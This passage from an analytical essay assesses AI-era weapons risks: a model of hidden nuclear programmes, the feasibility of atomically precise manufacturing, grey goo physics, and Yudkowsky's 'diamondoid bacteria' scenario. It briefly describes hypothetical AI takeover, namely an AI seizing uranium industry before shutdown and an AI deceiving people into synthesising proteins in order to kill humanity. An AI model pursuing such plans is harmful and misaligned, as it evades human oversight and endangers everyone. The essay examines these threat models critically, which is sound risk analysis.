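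Their reason is mainly institutional. Companies constantly improve general-purpose AI because customers pay for it, and a model that gets better at physics and engineering also becomes more useful to a weapons programme. Detection, by contrast, improves in jumps, usually after a scandal, as when the discovery of Iraq's programme led to broader inspection powers. Useful new detection tools can go unused for years while governments argue about sovereignty and commercial secrets.

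In a simple model of this balance, *P* is the ability to evade detection, *D* is the ability to detect, and the difference between them is *P* − *D*. In 2025 *P* starts at 20 and *D* at 50. *P* then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents the limits of materials and physics. *D* rises by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In a more ambitious version, which Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot", *D* rises by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six. In the model, the probability that a state somewhere in the world starts a secret programme is about 5 per cent a year, and the chance of discovery never falls below 10 per cent, however good the concealment.

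The table gives the probability of at least one undetected programme within ten years. "More attempts" means the rate of secret programmes can rise to four times its normal level once states see that hiding them has become easy.

| Scenario | Initial doubling time of *P* | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | More attempts | Moonshot and more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
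| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the model, detectors catch about 98 per cent of programmes when they lead by ten points and about 12 per cent when they trail by ten, so the result depends almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. With limited AI and ordinary detection, this happens after 6.3 years, leaving 3.7 years in which hiding usually works. Multiplying those 3.7 years by the 5 per cent annual rate of attempts and the 90 per cent that then escape gives an expected 0.17 undetected programmes, or a 16 per cent chance of at least one. With transformative AI, concealment overtakes detection after about 13 months. The moonshot barely helps because it delays this by only about four months.

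Some of the results follow directly from the assumptions. The ceiling for concealment is 120, while the ceiling for detection is 59, or 82 with the moonshot, so concealment always overtakes detection eventually. Even the lowest risk estimate, under 1 per cent, depends on stopping at ten years, about four months before the curves would cross. The 76 per cent estimate comes largely from the assumption that success tempts more states to try, which is a guess about politics. Allison and Herzog state that raising the minimum chance of discovery from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of about 6 per cent in the expected number of undetected programmes.

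They acknowledge most of this. They call the model a way to structure the analysis, not a forecast, and say it leaves out the real political causes of proliferation. The weakest assumption is probably the growth rate, which applies the pace of progress in chips and language models to every part of hiding a weapons programme, though most of such a programme is buildings, machinery and people.

There is also evidence that AI can help with detection. Shaw and colleagues describe a project that applied machine learning to more than 4 million trade records and produced 50 new leads. Automated data preparation identified twice as many potentially high-risk firms and people as earlier manual work had. Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues built a 3D model of a factory shown in a North Korean propaganda video and matched its odd arrangement of windows to satellite pictures. They did this by hand with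 free software, and AI could do much of the searching. These examples show that detection can improve cheaply, but not that it will keep pace with efforts to evade it.

The model also covers only states. Allison and Herzog explicitly exclude an AI that pursues its own goals, and a small group would need far more than good concealment. They suggest that AI might help established nuclear powers develop pure fusion warheads, but give no argument that it could solve the trigger problem.

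### If AI ran the factories

The discussion so far assumes that AI only advises people, who still have to build and run the plants. AI "cannot produce" uranium or plutonium only in the sense that a physicist cannot, since both would need factories to do it. If AI and robots could build and run those factories, the material might become much cheaper. An automated plant would also need few workers, so there would be fewer people to train, pay or keep quiet. This is the most serious objection to the case in this section, because automation could lower both the material and the organisational barriers.

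Besides clever software, producing fissile material this way would require machines that could handle ore and corrosive chemicals, make precise parts, repair breakdowns and run reliably for long periods. Somebody would also have to supply the uranium, the electricity and the first generation of equipment. Allison and Herzog keep a ceiling on their curve because the supply of material limits what a programme can do, even with "superintelligent design aids".

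A rich cult might become able to afford Henry's plants, since a hundredfold reduction in cost would bring them down to about $6 million in today's money. But the cult would still need a site, a source of uranium and a way to buy or make the equipment without attracting attention. It would also need private control of very capable automated industry, which governments and large companies would almost certainly have first.

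A large mining and processing complex would show up in satellite pictures and trade records whether people or robots ran it. A small centrifuge plant is already hard to find, and it would stand out even less in a country full of new automated factories. Inspectors would have AI too, but they would have many more buildings to check. AI could therefore realistically make a secret programme easier for a state with its own uranium and territory, although the programme would produce an ordinary nuclear bomb.

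An AI acting for itself would have to take control of a uranium mine, a processing plant and an enrichment plant before anyone switched it off. If it could control that much industry without people noticing or being able to stop it, it would already have much of the power that the bomb was supposed to give it.

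## Building things atom by atom

A factory based on atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would fit on a desk and turn cheap chemicals into almost anything, including weapons. Such a factory is still only a proposal, but in 2025 and 2026 a company in Ottawa carried out some of the chemistry that critics had doubted, on a tiny scale, so older dismissals of the idea need some revision.

### What counts as APM

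Drexler gave a fairly exact description of APM for Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015). A factory would take in small molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Arrays of tiny devices would bind these molecules and guide them into chosen positions in a chosen order. A data file would specify the product, which could be big enough to pick up.

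Existing technologies have some of these features but not all. In carbon nanotubes, the atoms form a perfect pattern, but nobody can alter it at will. Chip factories can print any pattern, with some features less than a hundred atoms across, but they can't control where each atom goes. DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into a designed shape, comes closer, but its products are microscopic and made of DNA.

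Ordinary chemistry is also atomically precise, in that every aspirin molecule is the same. Drexler therefore dislikes the phrase "atom by atom", which he calls a "technically inaccurate popularization". His machines would mostly handle small molecules and let normal chemical reactions join them.

He also separates APM from the "molecular nanotechnology" of *Engines of Creation*, in which tiny mobile assemblers would build nearly anything. He considers that idea less certain and says APM does not include a universal assembler that could make every possible object. The distinction matters because much of the criticism addressed the assemblers, while much of the defence concerns the factory.

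### From one bond to a factory

Drexler worked out the factory's design in *Nanosystems* (1992). Its basic operation is mechanosynthesis, making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning atoms or molecules. A tool holding a reactive molecule presses it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, a bond forms, and the tool withdraws, leaving some atoms behind. Controlling the position can prevent the misplaced reactions that can occur when molecules collide at random in a flask.

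The tool must be accurate to about 0.1 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which is less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Heat makes that difficult because it keeps every part of a machine jiggling. If a part behaves like a weight on a spring of stiffness *k*, its typical displacement is √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*k*), where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, which is acceptable, but one with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.2 nanometres, twice the allowed error. Drexler therefore wanted parts made of diamond or something nearly as stiff, working in a vacuum to keep stray molecules from interfering.

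Each device would perform more than a million operations per second, and the factory would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation added one atom, a single device would need more than a trillion years, so finishing within 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. According to Jacob Rintamaki's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024), the assembler in the book has about 4 million atoms. If those were carbon atoms, all 5 × 10¹⁵ assemblers together would weigh less than half a gram, although the equipment to supply, power and cool them would weigh far more. Other machinery would join their products into progressively larger parts until the object was finished.

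Nobody could build that many devices one by one, so the factories would have to build more factories. Drexler estimated that a production system could double itself in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, one gram of machinery would become a tonne after 20 doublings, or a little over two days. The factories would need a steady supply of chemicals, power and cooling, so they would be quite different from machines that copy themselves in the wild.

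### The argument from biology

Ribosomes assemble proteins in living cells by joining amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity, start from the ribosome in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that algae are solar-powered factories, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that can copy themselves in less than a day. Proteins also help to build materials that are not protein, such as the mineral in bone and the tough lignin in wood.

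But ribosomes work in water with about twenty kinds of amino acid, and nothing in nature assembles diamond this way. An obvious objection is that if machines could do this, evolution would have produced them over several billion years.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to this. Proteins hold their folded shapes mostly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. This weakness helps evolution, because a random mutation can change a loosely held shape a little and occasionally improve it. A change to a tightly bonded structure is less likely to produce anything useful. Evolution is also slow and wasteful. Even a mutation that improves reproduction by 3 per cent, a large advantage, takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and 94 per cent of such mutations die out first.

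Evolution also can't plan ahead. If an improvement needs five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 has all five. In giraffes, a nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, because the same route was short in fish. An arm for placing atoms would be useless until it was complete, so evolution would probably never have produced one, even if it were quite easy to build.

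This removes the objection but does not show that the arm would work. As evidence of what stronger materials could do, they cite Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell. It is a diamond pressure vessel a thousandth of a millimetre across, and Freitas calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. A person with enough of these cells could hold their breath for about four hours. They admit that the exact design might fail and that building it is "another matter entirely". Freitas calculated the performance of a finished cell, but the difficulty with APM has always been making such objects.

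They propose making such things by having ribosomes produce proteins that handle other materials, then using those proteins to make smaller and more precise tools. They consider it "almost certainly possible" for genes to code for tiny machines that manipulate individual atoms. That may be true, but this step needs evidence more than any other, and there is none from biology.

### Fingers, heat and water

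The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, which are football-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he argued that a machine could not control a chemical reaction without gripping the ten or so atoms involved. Its fingers would themselves be made of atoms, making them too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

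Drexler replied in an open letter, published by the Foresight Institute, that his proposed assemblers "neither have nor need" such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes reliably bring reactive molecules together without them. The two men argued the point at greater length in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003 (*Drexler Smalley Debate*). By then, according to the Foresight Institute, Smalley agreed that an assembler could use something like an enzyme to do precise chemistry. The institute is hardly neutral, since Drexler co-founded it. Smalley still disagreed with Drexler, now objecting that enzymes need water and that chemistry in water can't produce steel or silicon crystals.

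Drexler had the stronger argument about fat fingers. The objection applied to a machine he had not proposed, though his popular writing about bonding atoms in almost any pattern had encouraged the misunderstanding. Stickiness is a real problem, because a tool has to hold its cargo firmly enough to carry it and then release it at the right moment. Researchers have struggled with this ever since.

The physicist Richard Jones, author of *Soft Machines*, raised harder questions without claiming that APM was impossible. At the scale of a protein, heat shakes everything violently, water behaves like treacle, and objects stick together because they have so much surface for their volume. Cells make use of these conditions. Proteins fold partly because water drives their oily parts inward, and molecular motors use the random shaking to move. Drexler's machines would need stiff parts to resist the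 shaking, and they would have to keep water out. But the atoms on a bare, stiff surface tend to rearrange themselves or bond to whatever touches them, and the factory would have to bring raw material into its vacuum without letting in anything else.

Rintamaki, who hopes to run such experiments, thinks *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with several of Jones's criticisms, including the one about accuracy. He seems to be right about heat, at least in theory, because the spring formula predicts that a stiff part would wobble little enough. The questions about surfaces are harder to answer with a general formula because the answers depend on each part's chemistry. Jones told Open Philanthropy that nobody knew how to get from soft, protein-like machines to hard ones, but that he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds.

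Congress asked the National Research Council to judge whether molecules that assemble themselves could be a basis for manufacturing. The council responded in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of the federal nanotechnology programme. It concluded that they could for simple materials and devices, but probably not for complex ones, because every extra part is another chance for an error. It also considered Drexler's alternative of guiding each reaction, and found no specific flaw in his calculations. But it would not rely on them, because nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of a factory that worked this way.

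The committee recommended experiments, which delighted supporters. The Foresight Institute announced the report under the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The headline was accurate, but one would also expect a committee to recommend experiments if it did not know whether the idea would work. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature. Open Philanthropy found that the Royal Society's brief discussion was mostly about assemblers and might not apply to the factory.

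### The attempt on diamond

People had already moved single atoms by then. In 1990, IBM researchers used the needle of a microscope to spell out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on cold nickel. The xenon atoms rested on the metal without forming chemical bonds. In 2003, a Japanese team came much closer to mechanosynthesis by using mechanical force alone to pick up single silicon atoms from a silicon surface and put them back.

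The main attempt to go further was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started informally in 2000. They wanted to build a diamond factory out of diamond parts, and identified four requirements, which were diamond mechanosynthesis, a way to assemble the parts under computer control, a way to run millions of assembly lines at once, and software to design it all. The fullest critical history is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who was investigating Yudkowsky's claim that an AI might kill everyone with diamond-like nanomachines. It reports that the collaborators expected to have diamond mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and mass parallel assembly by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

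Almost all their published work was theoretical. One paper, which titotal examines in detail, simulated the most basic step in building diamond, placing a pair of carbon atoms on its surface. The tool was a small cage of carbon atoms with two germanium atoms at its tip, which held the carbon pair. When the tool touched the diamond, the pair also bonded to the surface, lowering the energy by about 3 electronvolts, an encouraging result. Pulling the tool away then took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could easily supply.

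But pulling the tool away could also tear the carbon pair back off the diamond, which took about 1 electronvolt less energy than leaving it there. In simulations of the moving atoms, the step failed four times out of five with the germanium tool and every time with a silicon one. The tools also tended to fuse if they met, or to tear hydrogen atoms off one another, which would be a problem for a factory with trillions of them.

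A later paper reported that the first simulation had been too simple, and that in a better one the germanium tool left the carbon behind every time. titotal finds it "very weird and unlikely" that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy state, but admits not knowing enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force. A steady pull can leave atoms in a state they would rarely reach by themselves, so the later result could be right. But the two simulations gave success rates of 20 and 100 per cent for the same step, so it needs to be tested by experiment.

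Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham tried to place carbon atoms on diamond. He had been a sceptic, and joined the project after a long correspondence about it. His was the only experimental team. Its work on diamond started in 2008 and lasted ten months, but it produced only a few poor images and never got as far as placing carbon atoms. Diamond is much harder to prepare than silicon, which is easy to clean by heating it to about 1,200 °C. Repairing a damaged microscope tip is also harder. When working on silicon, gently pushing the tip into the surface often repairs it, but when working on diamond, the tip has to be moved to a metal sample and back. The team turned to silicon, where it made a mechanical switch that the tip could flip.

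This failure is better evidence about the limits of microscopes than about whether a diamond factory is possible. The effort was also tiny. The Nanofactory Collaboration estimated that its participants contributed time and equipment worth about $200,000 a year until 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010, when it had 25 participants in four countries. The missed deadlines do show that its leaders could foresee little of the practical difficulty. Others also predicted dates that proved too early. In 1995 Drexler suggested 2015 as a rough date for molecular nanotechnology, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010.

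### Silicon in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 titotal found hardly any publications on diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013, called the field "fairly dead", and guessed that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. But some of the field's researchers had continued working in private. The chemist Damian Allis joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, according to his biography in the announcement of *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The firm became CBN Nano Technologies after the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. Freitas and Merkle are among the many co-authors of its recent papers.

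The company's main advance is a new way of using the scanning tunnelling microscope. Normally, the microscope moves a sharp needle over a surface while a tiny current passes between them, and changes in the current reveal the surface's shape. Chemistry with such a needle is unreliable because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse arrangement, in which the probe has a flat, clean silicon tip and tall molecules are scattered on the surface below it. Each upright molecule acts as a needle that produces an image of the probe, and can also serve as a tool for working on it.

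The tool molecule is a rigid cage containing one germanium atom. It stands on three legs and carries a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped by a protective iodine atom. Allis wrote in a New Year post that its design approach was many years old, so the theoretical work was not wasted. The scientists knock off the iodine with a voltage, line up the exposed carbon with a target atom, and turn the voltage off. They move the tool and target together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until something changes. In the first experiment, the tool was supposed to pull a single hydrogen atom off the probe. The energy barrier was about 1.2 electronvolts at a distance and disappeared when the tool was close enough.

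Two later papers reported adding and removing heavier atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) covered the silicon with hydrogen, then removed two hydrogen atoms so the carbon pair could attach there. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon. The results of all three papers are below.

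| Operation | Silicon surface | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-covered | 27 of 28 |
| Add a pair of carbon atoms | Hydrogen-covered | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Add a second pair beside the first | Hydrogen-covered | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | Hydrogen-covered | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair as well | Hydrogen-covered | 27 of 32 (84%) |
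| Add a pair of carbon atoms | Bare | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove silicon with a redesigned tool | Bare | 163 of 163 |

The largest carbon pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. The patterns stayed intact for days or weeks at 4 degrees above absolute zero. The four-carbon chain had never been reported before. Making it required bonding new carbon to carbon already in place, which building any carbon object would also require.

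These results are the best reply so far to the "sticky fingers" objection, because the tool bonds strongly to its cargo and still releases it when it should. The tool's germanium–carbon bond was calculated to be slightly stronger than the new silicon–carbon bond (5.20 electronvolts against 5.14), so the silicon–carbon bond should have broken. In practice, the germanium–carbon bond nearly always broke instead, which shows how little bond energies alone can predict. This does not settle which of the two versions of the old diamond simulation was right, because the energy difference there was much larger, and here it was so small that the calculation may simply have been off.

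Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, from a newsletter on cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later), points out that Drexler never denied that manufacturing would also need many reactions, error correction and automation. That is fair, but these requirements are now the main obstacles. If the success rates in the table hold for each step, the four steps that make the pair of four-carbon chains would all succeed about 70 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, a sequence of 100 steps would finish without a mistake less than 5 per cent of the time. The medical robots that Freitas has designed would contain billions of atoms, so building one would require either extraordinarily reliable steps or a machine that could find and repair its mistakes.

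Blue and colleagues have made a small start on repair. Their redesigned tool, which has carbon in place of the germanium atom, removed silicon in every trial, including 100 at the less extreme temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero. It sometimes unintentionally dislodged a second atom, which another tool could then pick up. They used this method to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms. They also had the sort of trouble Jones had described. After they removed two atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms around the gap spontaneously rearranged into a new structure, even at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

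Almost everything else a factory needs is missing. The microscope handles one molecule at a time, each tool can deliver its cargo only once, and the scientists recheck the surface after every small movement. Chemists make the tools by ordinary methods and scatter them at random. Rintamaki's list of milestones still ahead includes three-dimensional structures, motors, assemblers and the first object large enough to see. The carbon chains are perhaps a first step towards three dimensions, but nobody has made even a simple moving part this way. The company also has patents and a commercial interest in atomically precise manufacturing, and does not share the underlying data, which will make it harder for other laboratories to build on the work.

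### The route through proteins

Drexler's preferred route starts with proteins rather than microscopes. In 1981 he proposed designing proteins that would act as molecular machinery, and using them to build better machinery. The plan stalled because protein design turned out to be extremely hard. A protein's function depends on how its chain of amino acids folds, and for decades nobody could reliably predict how a chain would fold, let alone choose a chain that would fold into a desired shape.

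AI has largely solved that problem. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and newer programs generate sequences for shapes that don't exist in nature. In 2025, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported using such tools to design working enzymes from scratch, with overall shapes unlike those of their natural counterparts. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler concludes that the route he proposed in 1981 is open again.

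Drexler's next stage is a sort of 3D printer made of biological molecules and working in liquid. Stepping motors controlled by light would move its head about a nanometre at a time. The head would expose chosen spots on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach there. The printer's parts would be too soft to position small molecules accurately, so it would have to build a stiffer machine, which would then build an even stiffer one. Drexler concedes that this chain of developments "remains long", with several generations of materials and devices still to come. He expects design to be the bottleneck at each stage, and AI to determine how fast the work proceeds.

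Designing a factory is much harder than designing one protein. titotal also asks how a soft biological machine would stop two tools from sticking together, and why it would hold a tool more steadily than a computer-controlled microscope does. Other molecular machines have similar limits. Researchers have folded DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. A British team built a molecular arm, not made of DNA, that picks up a cargo molecule on one side and sets it down on the other when the acidity of the liquid changes, but the arm can make only that one movement. A general factory would need arms that could follow varied instructions and build something other than soft molecules.

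Cells already make molecular machines by the trillion, but they make them out of soft protein. CBN's microscope can place carbon on a hard surface with great accuracy, though only a few atoms at a time. Nobody has shown how to combine the cells' scale of production with the microscope's accurate placement of hard material. Doing so would be roughly the transition from soft to hard machines that Jones doubted.

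### From precision to weapons

Some atomic precision is undisputedly possible, since ribosomes have always had it and people have now achieved a limited version on silicon. It is much less clear whether a general factory is possible. In the comments on titotal's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave about 80 per cent odds that some arrangement of atoms would work as a diamond-like factory able to copy itself, while titotal gave 0 to 10 per cent. Both thought it at least 95 per cent likely that something more impressive than bacteria could exist if any material were allowed. These are guesses, and the second standard is much easier to meet than the first, because something could easily be more impressive than a bacterium and still be unable to make a drone.

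Moriarty thinks molecular manufacturing might work for a limited range of materials. That would still be an enormous achievement, but its usefulness would depend heavily on which materials. A factory that could make only stiff carbon parts would be useful for only some machines.

If somebody did build a general factory, it could certainly make weapons, as any well-equipped workshop can. Open Philanthropy expected APM to make new weapons much easier to develop, and to let people produce them quickly and cheaply with very little industry. Somebody would still have to design each weapon, and the factory could use only the elements it was given. The need for the right elements severely limits its use for nuclear weapons, because mechanosynthesis rearranges atoms without changing their nuclei and so cannot turn carbon or silicon into plutonium. It might make centrifuges much cheaper, but their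 owner would still need uranium to enrich.

Cheap weapons don't depend on atomic precision. Drexler now says nanotechnology matters less than readers might think, because "relatively mundane" advances in robotics and automated production would have broadly similar effects. If he is right, ordinary factories run by robots could do much of what people fear from a desktop factory, and do it sooner, though they would be bigger and easier to find.

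## Self-replicating machines and insect-sized drones as weapons

Popular writers call both self-replicating nanomachines and insect-sized drones "nanoweapons", though a drone one centimetre long is far above the nanoscale, at ten million nanometres. A self-replicating machine would build copies of itself from materials around it, so an attacker would have to make only one, but nobody knows whether such a machine can exist. Insect-sized drones are clearly possible, because insects already fly, navigate and find people, but somebody would have to manufacture, charge and deliver every one.

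### The arithmetic of grey goo

In the grey goo accident that Drexler described in *Engines of Creation*, tiny self-replicating machines would turn living things into more machines. The idea of self-replicating machines is older than that book. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the physicist Freeman Dyson said in a 1972 lecture that he expected people to learn to build them in the next century.

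The fear of self-replicating machines comes from repeated doubling. Suppose the first replicator weighs a picogram (10⁻¹⁵ kg), about as much as a common bacterium. All living things together contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg. To reach that mass, the replicators have to grow by a factor of 5.5 × 10²⁹, which takes about 99 doublings. After 50 doublings, they weigh only about a kilogram in total. The last ten doublings produce more than 99.9% of the final mass.

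The time this takes depends on how fast the machines copy themselves. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimates that the simplest replicator able to live off natural materials would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. The table compares this replicator with some living things.

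| Replicator | Time to double | Time for 99 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's smallest machine | 100 seconds | Under 3 hours |
| Fast-growing bacteria | 20 minutes | 33 hours |
| Duckweed, a floating plant | 2 days | Over 6 months |
| Fruit flies | 1 week | Nearly 2 years |

If nothing limited their growth, bacteria could cover the Earth in a day and a half. In more than three billion years they never have, because they run out of food, other organisms eat them, and their own waste poisons them. A self-replicating machine might avoid some of these limits, since nothing would have evolved to eat it and it might digest materials that bacteria can't. It would still need energy and the right elements, and it would have to get rid of its heat.

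### Energy, elements and heat

Ordinary rock contains very little usable energy, so grey goo would threaten life on the surface and not the whole planet. Living matter supplies both carbon and fuel, but too little fuel to turn all of that carbon into machines. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery would use about 100 megajoules, while burning a kilogram of wood releases about 19. The machines would therefore have to burn more than five kilograms of wood for every kilogram they built, and the burned carbon would escape as carbon dioxide. They would still destroy the biosphere before they ran short of fuel.

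Scarce elements would also slow the copying. The nanomachine designs that Freitas examined were 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, compared with 0.2 per cent for the human body. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, so a copy that would otherwise take 100 seconds could take more than an hour. A better design might need less sulphur, but it would probably run short of something else. A lack of iron limits plankton growth in the same way in parts of the open ocean.

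The most important limit is heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. Freitas calculates that a 4 °C rise in average temperature would let the surface radiate roughly an extra 10¹⁶ watts. Replicators that kept within that limit would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would heat the planet more and be easier to detect, and the fastest would boil the water and burn the biomass they feed on.

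The 20-month estimate looks too long. Freitas counts 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, but elsewhere in the paper assumes that the machines could weigh at most 23 per cent as much as the living matter they consumed. Counting only the mass of the machines gives about five months, or about two months with the lower carbon figure of 550 billion tonnes. The estimate also depends on how efficiently the machines use energy. In theory they might need a thousand times less, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and living cells, after billions of years of evolution, still need about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Heat therefore makes it very unlikely that grey goo could consume the biosphere in hours or days, but it does not rule out a catastrophe lasting a few months.

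### Noticing it and stopping it

Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring would catch every scenario in the paper early. The defences he proposes include infrared satellites to find unexplained hot spots, regular sampling of soil, sea and air, and a ban on building machines that can forage and copy themselves. Slow replicators might escape the satellites, but plant regrowth would partly offset the damage. The replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year to outpace that regrowth.

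Freitas's own "grey dust" case is much less reassuring. The machines would float in the air, run on sunlight and take their carbon from carbon dioxide. Their growth would stop accelerating once they began to shade one another. But in the fastest version, instruments could detect the dimming when the dust blocked 1 per cent of sunlight, and only three and a half hours later it would block nearly all of it. More sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning. Freitas proposes clearing the air with about 88,000 tonnes of defensive nanomachines carrying fine nets, which somebody would have to build and distribute in advance.

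Most of these defences assume that the defenders have nanotechnology as good as the attacker's. That assumption is reasonable if the technology spreads gradually, but not if a single state or AI develops it first and in secret. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* accepts that countermeasures would take significant effort, and argues against banning the research because a ban would mostly hold back the responsible groups who would develop those countermeasures. Bill Joy had already objected in 2000 that a defensive shield made of nanomachines might itself attack the biosphere. There is no evidence about how such a shield would behave, because nobody can build even one of the machines.

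### Factories that don't forage

In June 2004 Drexler, who had done more than anyone to start the fear of grey goo, tried to calm it by publishing the paper "Safe exponential manufacturing" with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The abstract, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, traces the fear to early proposals for small self-replicating machines. Phoenix and Drexler argue that nanotechnology doesn't need them.

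Factories like those in *Nanosystems* can build more factories while relying on outside supplies of chemicals and power. A free-living replicator would have to carry equipment to find and digest food, extract energy from it and store a complete set of plans, all in something the size of a bacterium. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarizes the paper's message that systems that do not replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient for manufacturing. Freitas thinks that a machine able to eat the biosphere is very unlikely to arise by accident.

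This is a convincing answer to the fear of an accident, because nobody running a factory would want the extra machinery, but it is less convincing as an answer to the fear of a weapon. Phoenix and Drexler accept that somebody could deliberately build a dangerous replicator, though it would be very difficult and there would be little incentive to do it, and they want governments to prohibit it. Armies would have little use for a weapon that also destroyed their own country. An AI with no factories and no need for a living biosphere might have more use for one. Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues, such as strategic competition between countries. But free-living replicators still appear in arguments about AI, where they could be built on purpose.

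### Diamondoid bacteria

The best-known scenario for self-replicating weapons comes from a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI gets people to make proteins whose purpose they don't understand, then uses the proteins to build better tools. Those tools eventually make "diamondoid bacteria", tiny diamond-like machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They spread around the world on the wind and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and he expects a real one to find something better.

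If the machines worked, the scenario would satisfy all five premises. Their raw material would be everywhere, and they would need no factory once the first one existed. They would probably produce too little waste heat to give warning, because killing people would require far less machinery than consuming the biosphere.

The chemistry is much harder to accept. Freitas's grey dust is nearly the same machine, and the calculations show that it would gather carbon and energy slowly. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere, so a machine with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre would need more than three hours to collect the carbon for one copy. Collecting enough solar energy would take between 3 and 15 hours of daylight. A smaller machine could copy itself faster, but ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds and would soon destroy it. The smallest machine that Freitas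 thinks could survive long enough to make many copies needs a graphite sunshade that accounts for about 99 per cent of its mass.

The air also contains almost no silicon or sulphur, which most published designs need. One of these designs is more than 91 per cent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen by mass, so Freitas considers a machine made almost entirely of these elements very difficult but theoretically possible.

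Richard Jones's question about how to get raw material into a vacuum is even harder to answer for a machine that operates in the open air. The molecular fragments that add carbon to diamond also react with water and oxygen, yet the machine would have to take in air to get its carbon. Filling the interior with water, as in a cell, would stop many of the parts from sticking together but would destroy the fragments. A diamond shell also can't stretch and divide as a cell's membrane does, and diamond is very hard to take apart once formed.

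Diamondoid bacteria might still be possible. A clever design might keep the vacuum in a small sealed chamber, or make each new shell in sections. But nobody has a detailed design that solves these problems together. The Ottawa experiments are far from providing one, since they needed extreme cold and a microscope that was enormous compared with a bacterium. A superintelligence might find solutions that chemists have missed, if any exist.

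Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on diamond, since any sufficiently deadly replicator would do. An engineered organism made of proteins and fats would avoid most of these problems, and bacteria already copy themselves in 20 minutes. But such an organism would be a germ, and people have immune systems, medicines and public health services to fight it. Biologists have identified one hypothetical kind of germ that some of these defences might not stop.

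### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. For example, their proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria, which are on Choussat's list of possible weapons, would use the opposite form of every one of these molecules. No such organism exists, and as far as anyone knows, none ever has.

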